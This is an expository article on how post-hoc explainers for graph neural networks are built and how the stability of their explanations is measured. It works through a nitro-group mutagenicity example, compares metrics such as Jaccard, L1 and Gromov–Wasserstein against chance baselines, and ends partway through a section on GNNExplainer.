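# Stability of post-hoc explanations for graph neural networks across different inputs

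## Graph neural networks and how their predictions are explained

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a social network is a graph of people and friendships. A GNN can learn from examples to predict, say, whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes mutations in DNA), but it doesn't explain its predictions. Post-hoc explainers take a trained GNN and try to identify the edges or node properties that mattered for a given prediction. Sometimes a small change to the molecule doesn't change the prediction but does change the explanation, and then it is unclear which of the two explanations, if either, shows what the GNN's prediction depended on. An explanation is more stable the less it changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction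 stays the same.

### Message passing

Each node starts with a feature vector, a short list of numbers. For an atom the vector usually records the element: a one in the slot for carbon, nitrogen or whatever it is, and zeros elsewhere. The GNN then updates all the vectors in rounds called layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a layer into three computations, which together go by the name of message passing:

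$$m_{ij}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$M_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{m_{ij}^{(l)} : j \in N(i)\}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(M_i^{(l)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after $l$ layers, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. MSG computes a message for each pair of neighbours and can take the edge's type into account. AGG pools a node's incoming messages, typically by taking their sum, mean or maximum. UPDATE combines the pooled message with the node's old vector. Training sets the numerical weights inside these functions. A node's vector after the last layer is its embedding.

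A simplified GNN with no weights shows what accumulates in an embedding. Each layer only adds a node's vector to those of its neighbours, and each vector has entries for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, in that order, with hydrogen left out. In this example, a ring of six carbons has an NO2 group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) on one carbon and the rest of the molecule attached to the opposite side. The nitrogen starts as (0, 1, 0) and becomes (1, 1, 2) after one layer, the sum of itself, one carbon and two oxygens. The carbon that holds the group goes from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0). Its oxygen entry is still 0 because the oxygens are two bonds away. In the second layer, that carbon adds its neighbours' new vectors and becomes (10, 2, 2), with the oxygen count coming from the nitrogen's vector.

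Each layer carries information one edge further. After L layers, a node's embedding depends only on the nodes at most L edges away, which are called its L-hop neighbourhood or receptive field. Ying and colleagues build their explainer on the fact that whatever explains a prediction about a node must lie inside that neighbourhood. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained three-layer GNNs for the experiments in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, so in molecular graphs each atom's embedding covers everything within three bonds.

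How the embeddings become a prediction depends on the task. In node classification, a small neural network turns each node's embedding into a class for that node (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). In graph classification, the model first combines all the embeddings into one vector, again by mean, maximum or sum, and then classifies that vector. Deciding whether a molecule is mutagenic is graph classification, so every atom feeds into the prediction, however far apart the atoms are.

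### The NO2 example

One of the field's standard test cases is a set of 4,337 molecules labelled for their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues call this set MUTAG. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of explainers, calls it Mutagenicity and uses MUTAG for a different set of 188 molecules, so two results "on MUTAG" may come from different datasets.

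Chemists know that carbon rings with an NO2 or NH2 group attached are mutagenic, so explanations in this example can be compared with a known answer. Whether a GNN trained on these molecules relies on the same group has to be checked separately on the model. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports such a check, using six sets of 1,000 artificial graphs with between zero and five NO2 groups per graph and the other settings the same. The more NO2 groups a graph contained, the more certain the GNN became that it was a mutagen. This is decent evidence for the one GNN in the experiment, but another GNN with the same accuracy could rely on something else that tends to occur with NO2 in the training data.

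### From scores to a subgraph

Explainers usually output a mask. An edge mask gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, and a feature mask does the same for the entries of the feature vectors. Some methods score nodes instead. Longa and colleagues compare edge and node masks on one scale by converting edge masks to node masks, giving each node the average score of its edges. They acknowledge that the conversion loses information.

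A list of forty edge scores is hard to read, so researchers reduce it to a smaller set of edges that can be drawn. One way is to drop every edge that scores below a threshold, such as 0.5. The other is to keep the k highest-scoring edges, which fixes the size of the explanation in advance. Luo and colleagues set k to the number of edges in the pattern for artificial graphs with a planted pattern, and to 10 for molecules. The remaining edges form a subgraph, which is what people usually mean by "the explanation".

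If k, the number of bonds kept, is larger than the number the model relied on, the explanation also includes the next-highest-scoring bonds, however low their scores. In graph classification, the remaining edges may also be disconnected. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the explanation should be a single chemical group, but if the remaining edges form two separate NO2 groups, this discards one of them.

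Even the ideal explanation for the running example is slightly ambiguous. It could mark only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, or also the carbon–nitrogen bond that joins the nitro group to the ring. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues for including the carbon–nitrogen bond, because masking all three bonds detaches the group from the ring and should push the prediction towards non-mutagenic.

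### Faithfulness and sufficiency

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible if it looks right to a person who knows the subject. Longa and colleagues measure the two separately, and work on mutagenic molecules shows why researchers should. Ying and colleagues, in one example, count the carbon ring among the things their explainer correctly found. Luo and colleagues point out that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, and they criticize the same explainer for marking the rings and only part of an NO2 group in one molecule. Both judgments rest on chemistry and the statistics of the dataset, so neither establishes whether the GNN used the ring. It might have, since a model can respond to the combination of ring and group.

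Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, so researchers use stand-ins. The commonest is sufficiency: delete everything except the explanation, run the GNN on what is left, and see whether the prediction survives. Kosan and colleagues define it as the share of graphs for which it does. (Longa and colleagues use the same word for the average drop in the predicted probability over many thresholds, where lower is better. Here sufficiency always means the share.)

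An explanation can be sufficient to reproduce a prediction and still be unfaithful to how the model made it. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy task. The GNN receives a star-shaped graph with edges of several colours and must predict whether, for instance, black edges outnumber blue ones. This requires counting every black and every blue edge. But a single black edge is enough to produce the answer "more black", because one is more than zero. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient set therefore keeps one edge and recovers only 16.7% of the edges that matter. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, did about as poorly, recovering 16.8%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this error hindsight bias, because the search starts from the known answer and finds an easy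 way to reproduce it, which need not be how the model reached it.

The test can also wrongly reject a correct explanation. An isolated NO2 group is a three-atom fragment unlike anything in the training data, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that GNNs can become unstable on graphs whose nodes have far fewer neighbours than usual. If the prediction flips, the explanation may be incomplete, or the GNN may be unreliable on such an unusual input. Their method, GraphMask, partly avoids this problem by replacing the messages along dropped edges with a learned constant vector instead of deleting them.

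### Two ways to sort explainers

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) groups the methods that explain single predictions by how they obtain their scores. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Perturbation methods mask parts of the graph, run the GNN again and check how the prediction changes. Decomposition methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, distribute the output score backwards through the layers to the input. Surrogate methods fit a simple, interpretable model to the GNN's behaviour around one input and derive the explanation from that model.

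Explainers also differ in whether they are fitted separately to each graph or trained once on many. GNNExplainer is a per-graph explainer. For each prediction, it starts from a random mask and adjusts it by gradient descent, and it reuses nothing from one molecule to the next. PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, is a trained explainer, a neural network fitted once on many graphs and then applied to new ones without further fitting. It takes the embeddings of the two atoms at the ends of a bond and outputs a score for the bond, using the same weights for every bond in every molecule.

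How a method produces an explanation and whether it is trained across inputs are separate questions, but the literature often confuses them. PGExplainer and GraphMask are perturbation methods, since both learn by masking edges and checking the prediction, but they are also trained explainers. Yuan and colleagues group them with GNNExplainer, although they note that GNNExplainer fits each graph individually while PGExplainer shares one predictor across the dataset. *PAGE* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this sharing its main division, between "parameterized" and "non-parameterized" methods, but classes surrogate methods such as GraphLime and PGM-Explainer as "parameterized". By Yuan and colleagues' account, this is a mistake, because GraphLime fits a new model to the surroundings of each node it explains, and PGM-Explainer perturbs the given graph and fits a new model to the results.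 Both methods have parameters, but neither reuses them from one input to the next.

| Signal | Work done afresh for each input | Network trained once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | input gradients | none in the survey |
| Perturbation | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer, GraphMask |
| Decomposition | layer-wise relevance propagation | none in the survey |
| Surrogate model | GraphLime, PGM-Explainer | none in the survey |

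(The survey is that of Yuan and colleagues, and the table shows only some of its methods.)

Papers use different terms for these two kinds of method. Kosan and colleagues call the per-graph methods transductive and the trained ones inductive. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the trained ones amortised, because the computation needed for fitting is spread over a dataset. The word "learned" does not distinguish the two kinds, because GNNExplainer also learns, although it discards what it learned after each graph.

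The stability of explanations seems to depend more on whether the explainer is trained across many graphs or fitted to each one separately than on the signal it uses. A toy task with coloured edges hints at how large the effect of this choice can be. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran both kinds of GraphMask on it, with the same perturbation signal. The version trained across graphs recovered all of the edges that mattered, while the separately fitted version recovered 26.2%. This is a single artificial task designed to bring out hindsight bias, and it measures faithfulness, so it does not establish an effect on stability. But comparing GNNExplainer with input gradients could not have isolated the effect, because those methods use different signals and both start afresh for each example.

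### One extra edge

We can add one edge to the earlier molecule with the NO2 group on its ring, connecting a carbon next to the one that holds the group to a carbon at the far end of the molecule. This changes no atoms and leaves the NO2 group intact. (The bond might not be possible in a real molecule, but the GNN accepts any graph.) In this hypothetical example, the model still predicts "mutagenic" with nearly the same confidence.

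In the simplified GNN that only adds vectors, the nitrogen's vector after two layers is (4, 4, 4) with or without the new edge. After three layers it is (16, 10, 12) without the edge and (17, 10, 12) with it, because the far carbon is now three bonds from the nitrogen. The effect of the new edge spreads faster in some architectures. The graph convolutional network, a widely used type of GNN, scales each message according to how many neighbours the sending and receiving atoms have, so the extra edge also rescales messages along unchanged bonds.

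Suppose an explainer scores the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds at 0.91 and 0.90, the carbon–nitrogen bond at 0.62 and one of the ring bonds at 0.60. (The numbers are invented.) With k = 3, the explanation is the NO2 group and its bond to the ring, which is what a chemist would hope for. On the altered graph, the carbon–nitrogen bond scores 0.59 and the ring bond 0.61. The explanation now includes the ring bond instead of the carbon–nitrogen bond, even though the scores have barely changed.

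Kosan and colleagues added randomly chosen edges to graphs from several datasets and compared the explanations before and after. The explanations changed for every method they tested, though much more for some than for others. Yuan and colleagues write that a good explanation should, among other things, stay similar when a small change to the input leaves the prediction unaffected.

When the explanation changes but the predicted class does not, the cause is less obvious. The explainer may have selected differently among bonds with nearly equal scores, in which case the change is an artefact of the method. But the embeddings did shift, and the GNN may have come to rely slightly more on the ring while predicting the same class. In that case the new explanation is correct, and an explainer that kept marking the old bonds would be wrong despite being stable.

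## What it means for an explanation to stay constant, and how it is measured

Researchers use "stable" to mean different things when they describe an explainer. One team may add an edge to each molecule and compare the explanations before and after, while another may run the explainer twice on unchanged molecules. Some researchers also use "consistency" for what others call stability. An explainer can pass one of these tests perfectly and fail another. For example, input gradients involve no randomness, so they give the same scores every time they are run on the same molecule, but this doesn't show whether the scores would change if a bond were added.

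### Four things that can vary

In the strict sense, an explanation is stable if it stays similar after a small change to the input that doesn't alter the prediction. Yuan and colleagues define stability this way, as do Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju in *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) and Agarwal, Queen and colleagues in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2022), which introduced the GraphXAI software library. Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues call the same property "consistency" in *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* (2023), and define it for minor differences in graph structure.

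Cross-graph consistency is how similar explanations are across different graphs of one class, for example whether an explainer marks the same chemical group in every mutagenic molecule. Complete agreement isn't always correct. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues count both NH2 and NO2 on a carbon ring as valid explanations of mutagenicity, so a correct explainer might mark NH2 in one molecule and NO2 in the next. Another measure, which *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) calls contrastivity, compares explanations between classes and is higher the more they differ. Yuan and colleagues leave contrastivity out of their recommended measures because classes can share patterns, as mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules share carbon rings.

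Seed stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when a method that involves randomness is rerun on the same input. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, call this "consistency". They give the example of a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical dependencies as edges. A reviewer had written that a film wouldn't win any Academy Awards but would definitely win some hearts. GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts" on one run and "win academy awards" on the next. Zhao and colleagues compare runs by structural Hamming distance, which is the number of edges that appear in one explanation but not the other. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, call the same property "stability" and distinguish it from robustness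 to changes in the input.

It also matters what the researchers restart. GNNExplainer begins from a random mask each time, so a second call is enough to produce a different explanation. A trained explainer with fixed weights may return the same scores however often one calls it, and then the randomness only shows up when someone trains it again. Kosan and colleagues test for this by comparing three separately seeded instances of each explainer on the same GNN. Tai, Zhong and colleagues, in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, compare models trained from different seeds. In a self-interpretable GNN the explanation is part of the model, so a new seed changes the predictor and the explainer together. (The "self-consistency" in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) is a separate property, which researchers test by applying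 such a model to its own explanation.)

The last meaning is agreement across GNN architectures. Kosan and colleagues explain the predictions of a graph convolutional network and three other kinds of GNN, and treat the overlap between the explanations as another form of stability. Yuan and colleagues discuss a measure of this kind, called "consistency", and don't recommend it either, because two equally accurate models may have learned different relationships. If so, faithful explanations of the two models ought to differ, and low agreement does not indicate a flaw in the explainer.

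| What varies | Who compares it, and their word for it |
| --- | --- |
| The input, slightly | Yuan and colleagues, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, Kosan and colleagues: stability; Hajiramezanali and colleagues: consistency |
| The graph, within one class | no settled word; contrastivity for the comparison between classes |
| The random seed | Nerini and colleagues, Kosan and colleagues: stability; Zhao and colleagues, Tai and colleagues: consistency |
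| The GNN architecture | Kosan and colleagues: stability; Yuan and colleagues: consistency |

### Counting shared edges

Suppose a graph has 12 edges and an explainer marks 4 of them. After a slight change to the node features it again marks 4 edges, and 3 of them are the same as before. Kosan and colleagues would score this pair by Jaccard similarity, where $E$ and $E'$ are the two sets of marked edges:

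$$J(E,E') = \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

The sets share 3 of the 5 edges that appear in at least one of them, so their similarity is 0.6, where 1 means the explanations are identical.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju measure distance instead. They keep the top quarter of the edges or features, set the mask $M$ to 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and compute a normalised L1 distance. For a graph with $m$ edges, this is

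$$D_{L1}(M,M') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} |M_e - M'_e|$$

In the example, the explanation loses one edge and gains another, so the distance is 2/12, or about 0.17. Identical explanations have a distance of 0. The experiments perturb a node by rewiring its edges with a low probability, changing its features slightly, or both.

The L1 distance counts an edge that neither explanation marks as agreement, while the Jaccard similarity leaves it out. If the graph had 100 edges and everything else stayed the same, the Jaccard similarity would still be 0.6, but the L1 distance would fall to 0.02. An explainer that marks very few edges therefore gets a low L1 distance even if the edges it marks change, so a fair comparison requires explainers to mark the same share of edges.

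The "graph explanation stability" score in GraphXAI uses cosine distance and takes the worst case:

$$\mathrm{GES} = \max_{G' \in B(G)} \left(1 - \frac{M \cdot M'}{\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert M'\rVert}\right)$$

Here $M'$ is the explanation for the perturbed graph $G'$, and $B(G)$ is the set of perturbed graphs on which the GNN behaves almost as it does on $G$. Despite the name, a higher score means a less stable explainer. When both masks mark the same number of edges, the cosine distance is one minus the fraction of those edges they share, which is 1/4 in the example.

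The maximum distance can be much larger than the average. If an explainer gives the same explanation for nine perturbed copies and a completely different one for the tenth, the average distance is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. Researchers can only try a finite sample of perturbed graphs, and the maximum can rise but not fall as they try more, so a score from ten copies isn't comparable with a score from a hundred.

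Nerini and colleagues use the scores themselves, with no cut-off. They restrict the two lists of edge scores to the edges that can affect the prediction, divide each list by its length as a vector (so that $\lVert\hat{s}\rVert_2 = 1$), and average over $N$ pairs of runs:

$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1^{(n)} - \hat{s}_2^{(n)}\rVert_2}{2}\right)$$

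They score node features with a similar formula, averaging one distance for the target node with another for its neighbourhood. They apply the edge formula to repeated runs on one input, but it works for any two lists of scores over the same edges. If the scores in the example are all ones and zeros, the result is 0.65. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but the worst possible result is 0.29 when no edge has a negative score, because two non-negative vectors of length 1 are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart.

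### What chance alone would give

It is hard to interpret any of these numbers without knowing what two random explanations would score. (The derivations that follow are the author's own arithmetic, apart from the published results quoted with them.)

Take two random selections that each contain a fraction $p$ of the edges. A given edge is in the first and not the second with probability $p(1-p)$, and in the second and not the first with the same probability. The expected L1 distance is therefore

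$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 0.375 when $p$ is 25%. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju included a baseline that marks random edges, and its instability was 0.376 on a graph of credit defaulters and 0.378 on a citation network. The close match is good evidence that their normalisation does divide by the number of edges. It also puts other entries in their results in a different light, such as GNNExplainer's 0.375 and 0.376 on the same two graphs. A distance of 0.375 may look moderate on a scale that seems to run to 1, but at 25% the largest possible distance is 0.5, when the two selections have nothing in common.

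The baseline for random node features scored 0.426 on the credit graph, higher than the formula gives when 25% of features are selected. Selecting about 31% would give that score. Rounding up the number of selected features could explain the difference if each node has only a dozen or so features, though that is a guess.

For Jaccard similarity, suppose both selections contain $k$ of the $m$ edges. Each edge of the first selection is in the second with probability $k/m$, so they share $k^2/m$ edges on average, and the union has $2k - k^2/m$. Dividing one by the other gives

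$$\frac{k^2/m}{2k - k^2/m} = \frac{k}{2m-k}$$

This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. With $k = 4$ and $m = 12$, it gives 0.20, while averaging over all possible overlaps gives 0.22.

| Measure | 3 of 4 edges shared | Two random selections | Identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Normalised L1 distance | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0 |
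| Cosine distance | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Formula of Nerini and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1 |

The example scores better than chance on all four measures, but it is only one graph, and two random selections of 4 edges share at least 3 of them about once in 15 tries.

Chance levels also differ a lot between datasets. Kosan and colleagues fix the explanation at 10 edges in their tests of seeds and architectures. Their AIDS dataset consists mostly of small molecules, with about 16 edges per graph, and the formula gives a chance level of about 0.45. The chance level is 0.19 for Mutagenicity, with 31 edges per graph, and 0.05 for IMDB-B, which contains networks of film actors with 97 edges per graph. A Jaccard similarity of 0.45 would therefore be no better than guessing on AIDS but far better than guessing on IMDB-B. These chance levels are probably too low because they are calculated from the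 average graph size, and small graphs raise the average chance level. For example, any two 10-edge explanations of a graph with exactly 10 edges are identical.

Kosan and colleagues observe that explanations are less stable under noise on IMDB-B and attribute this to the larger number of edges to choose from. Stability would also be lower for random selections of a fixed size, so the explainers may not account for all of the drop. It would help if authors reported the chance level beside each score.

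Uniform random selection is a weak baseline, because an explainer that always marked the edges around the best-connected node would easily beat it without using the GNN.

### Stability measured through accuracy

Yuan and colleagues define stability as a comparison between two explanations, but their experiment compares each explanation with a known answer. They use BA-Shapes and BA-Community, two artificial datasets with planted patterns. For each node they attach two noise nodes at random within its L-hop neighbourhood and leave the planted pattern alone, and they do this ten times to get ten altered copies. The accuracy of an explanation is the probability that a random edge from the planted pattern scores higher than a random edge from outside it (this is the area under the ROC curve). If $A_0$ is the accuracy on the original and $A_1, \dots, A_{10}$ are the accuracies on the copies, the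 stability score is

$$\left|\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} (A_i - A_0)\right|$$

Lower is better.

However, accuracy can stay level while the marked edges change completely. Suppose 4 edges of the earlier 12-edge graph, a to d, form the planted pattern. On the original graph, the explainer ranks a and b at the top, then two wrong edges, then c and d, then the other six. It orders 28 of the 32 possible pairs of a right and a wrong edge correctly, so its accuracy is 0.875. On each altered copy, it ranks c and d at the top, then two different wrong edges, then a and b, then the rest. The accuracy is again 0.875, so the stability score is 0, the best possible value. But the top four edges before and after have none in common, so the Jaccard similarity at $k = 4$ is also 0, which is the worst possible value for that measure.

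With real molecules, too, an explanation could change while staying accurate. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues score accuracy against whichever valid explanation fits best, which is reasonable when a molecule has both an NO2 and an NH2 group. But an explainer that switched from one group to the other after a tiny change to the input would score as fully accurate both times.

The changes can also cancel out, because the formula takes the absolute value after averaging. If accuracy rises by 0.1 on five copies and falls by 0.1 on the other five, the score is 0.

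A more basic problem is that a poor explainer has little accuracy to lose. An explainer that gave every edge a fresh random score would have an expected accuracy of 0.5 before and after any change, so its expected drop in accuracy would be zero. DeepLift, a decomposition method borrowed from image models, may be an example. Of the five methods that Yuan and colleagues compared on BA-Shapes, it had the best stability score, 0.043, and the worst accuracy, 0.57. They noticed the problem and suggested treating the stability score as an error bar on the accuracy. That is sensible, but the score still doesn't show whether the marked edges stayed the same.

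### Explanations whose nodes don't correspond

To count shared edges, one has to know which edge in one graph corresponds to which edge in the other. That is easy after someone adds a bond to a molecule, because the old atoms are all still there. Two different molecules have no such correspondence, so Jaccard similarity can't measure cross-graph consistency at all. Hajiramezanali and colleagues build their metric on the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which doesn't need one. *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structured objects* (2018) sets out the mathematical theory. The idea is to find the cheapest way of matching the nodes of one graph to the nodes of the other, where a matching costs more if it pairs unlike nodes or distorts the distances between them. For two explanations the calculation goes like this:

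1. Give each node a weight, so that the weights in each graph add up to 1. Hohmeier, Fraiman and Moosmüller (2026), in *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space*, use equal weights, which means 1/3 for each atom of a three-atom explanation.
2. For each graph, write down the distance between every pair of its nodes, such as the number of bonds on the shortest path. Call these tables $C$ and $C'$.
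3. Write down the cost $M_{ij}$ of pairing node $i$ of the first graph with node $j$ of the second. A simple choice for molecules is 0 for two atoms of the same element and 1 otherwise.
4. Consider all the couplings $\pi$, where $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from node $i$ to node $j$. Every node has to send out all of its weight, and every node on the other side has to receive exactly its own. A node can split its weight among several partners, so the graphs can have different numbers of nodes.
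5. Compute the total cost of each coupling and take the lowest.

In one formula (in its simplest version, without exponents):

$$\mathrm{FGW}_\alpha = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[(1-\alpha)\,M_{ij} + \alpha\,\big|C_{ik} - C'_{jl}\big|\Big]\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

The term with $M$ penalizes pairing unlike atoms. The term with $C$ compares two pairs at a time. If atoms $i$ and $k$ are one bond apart, their partners $j$ and $l$ should be too. Both terms use the same coupling, as *Template based Graph Neural Network with Optimal Transport Distances* (2022) points out, so the calculation can't pair atoms by element for one term and by position for the other. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

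Suppose an explainer first marks both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of an NO2 group, which gives the chain O–N–O. After a small change, it marks one of those bonds and the carbon–nitrogen bond, which gives C–N–O. The best coupling pairs nitrogen with nitrogen, one oxygen with the remaining oxygen, and the other oxygen with the carbon. The distances within the two chains match, so the structural cost is zero. A third of the weight moves between unlike atoms, so the total is $(1-\alpha)/3$, or about 0.17 for $\alpha = 0.5$.

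If the second explanation is instead the whole NO2 group with its carbon, it has four atoms with a weight of 1/4 each. Each atom of the O–N–O chain can send 1/4 to its counterpart and the remaining 1/12 to the carbon. The feature cost is then 3/12, or 1/4, before multiplying by $1-\alpha$. The carbon also adds some structural cost because it has no counterpart in the chain.

*A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) shows that the distance approaches a comparison of node features alone as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and of structure alone as $\alpha$ goes to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the chains O–N–O and C–N–O have distance zero, although a chemist would consider them quite different explanations.

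When the tables contain shortest-path lengths, and $\alpha$ leaves some weight on both parts, a distance of zero means that the two graphs are the same up to the order of their nodes. This is just what a test of cross-graph consistency needs, since NO2 groups in two different molecules should count as the same explanation. For stability it can be a drawback. If a molecule has two NO2 groups and the explainer switches from one to the other, the Jaccard similarity is 0 but the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance is 0 as well, so one measure registers a complete change and the other registers none. (This assumes that the node features only record the element.)

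Disconnected explanations are also a problem, because no path joins their pieces and so there is no shortest-path length between them. Researchers have to assign a large number instead or use another table, such as one that records only which nodes are neighbours. Hajiramezanali and colleagues report that current explainers do poorly on their metric, and how poorly will depend on choices like these.

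### Near-ties and cut-offs

In the earlier example with one extra bond, the carbon–nitrogen bond's score fell from 0.62 to 0.59 and a ring bond's score rose from 0.60 to 0.61, while the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds stayed at 0.91 and 0.90. With $k = 3$, the two explanations share 2 bonds out of 4, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Nerini and colleagues' formula gives 0.99 for the same four scores.

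Both numbers are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The change is real for a chemist who sees only the drawing, because one bond in three has been replaced. The scores, which hardly changed, are a better test of whether the explainer's computation is fragile. Varying $k$ also helps to show where the instability comes from. In this example the Jaccard similarity is 1 for both $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ (if no other bond scores higher), so the instability is entirely due to cutting between two nearly equal scores.

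A cut-off can hide changes too. If the carbon–nitrogen bond had dropped from 0.85 to 0.62 and stayed in third place, the Jaccard similarity would be 1. Dividing by the vector's length hides changes that scale every score equally, so the formula of Nerini and colleagues still gives a perfect 1 when every score halves.

When edges are added to the graph, the explainer may mark one of them. If a new edge replaces an old one in a 10-edge explanation, the Jaccard similarity falls to 9/11, or 0.82, even if the old edges keep the same order.

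### Checking the prediction, and the random start

When an added edge flips the prediction from mutagenic to non-mutagenic, the explanation should change, and the explainer should not be penalized for it. Yuan and colleagues require the original and altered graphs to have the same prediction. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues require the same label and a difference of at most $\delta$ in the GNN's outputs or embeddings. If $\delta$ is small, this stricter condition would exclude a molecule whose predicted probability of being mutagenic fell from 0.95 to 0.55. With embeddings, it would also exclude at least some cases where the GNN gives the same answer but relies on something else to reach it.

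They describe both $\delta$ and the perturbations as infinitesimal, but an edge is either present or absent. In practice, someone has to choose a value for $\delta$, and a very small one may leave no altered graphs to test.

Other protocols are looser about whether the prediction must stay the same. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju say that the perturbations should not affect the prediction, but their formal definition of stability does not include this condition. Kosan and colleagues add random edges, and the main text of their paper states no condition on the prediction. Their Jaccard similarities may therefore combine cases where the explanation changed for no good reason with cases where it correctly reflected a changed prediction. This problem is probably worse when they add more edges.

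GNNExplainer starts from random values, which can distort the same tests. If researchers run it once on the original graph and once on the altered one, with different seeds, the difference between the explanations includes the variation between runs. On Mutagenicity, Kosan and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of only 0.46 to 0.47 between seeds on unchanged molecules. A similar value after adding an edge would suggest that the edge made little difference. Reusing the seed only partly fixes this, because the altered graph has one more edge and the random starting values may be assigned to different edges. A better test is to run the explainer several times on each graph, then compare the similarity of explanations between the two graphs with the similarity between runs on the same graph.

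## Explaining each graph separately

A GNN may rely on different parts of different molecules. It might classify most mutagens by their NO2 group and a few by a group that occurs in only a handful of training examples. An explainer that explains each graph separately is not influenced by the common cases, so it can mark the rare group in the molecules where that group mattered. Ying and colleagues make a similar point about node classification, where an edge can be essential for predicting one node's label and irrelevant to another's. They reject explanations based on the attention weights that some GNNs learn for edges, because these weights are the same for every node's prediction.

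Kosan and colleagues provide experimental support. For sufficiency, they recommend GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, a trained explainer from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*. They write that GNNExplainer has an "inherent advantage" because it fits its parameters to the graph it is explaining, and that its loss function directly targets sufficiency. However, no method did best on every dataset, and GNNExplainer's results varied across datasets.

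This is decent evidence that fitting an explanation to one graph finds subgraphs that reproduce the prediction. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because GNNExplainer optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. In the task with coloured edges, it found only one in six of the edges that mattered. Every prediction also needs its own optimisation, which adds computation. Luo and colleagues call the results "painstakingly customized" and object that they reveal little about the GNN as a whole.

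### Input gradients and integrated gradients

The cheapest per-graph explanation is a gradient. For node features, the explainer computes $\nabla_{x_u} f$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes with each entry of node $u$'s feature vector. Edges have no numerical value to vary, so He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give each edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$ and compute

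$$\mathrm{GRAD}(i,j) = \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}} \quad \text{at } \omega_{ij} = 1$$

where $z$ is the GNN's score before it becomes a probability.

A gradient only describes the output very close to the given input. Suppose that part of a GNN computes $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the number of oxygens near some atom. With two oxygens the gradient is 0, because a slightly larger or smaller $x$ would still give 1, and the oxygens look irrelevant. This is the saturation problem. Integrated gradients address it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$ to the real one:

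$$E = (x - \tilde{x}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt$$

With a baseline of 0 oxygens, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$. But the result depends on which baseline someone chooses. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju mention vectors of all zeros or all ones as possible choices, and with a baseline of 1 the result in this example would be 0 again.

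Ying and colleagues argue that gradients are unsuitable for graphs because a bond is either present or absent, and the gradient with respect to it can be very large, but only over a very small interval of weights. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to their own method, GNNExplainer, which uses gradients to adjust fractional edges. Gradients are consistently a strong baseline in published comparisons and often beat more sophisticated methods, as He and colleagues point out.

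### GNNExplainer step by step

Ying and colleagues start from a definition. The best explanation is the small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

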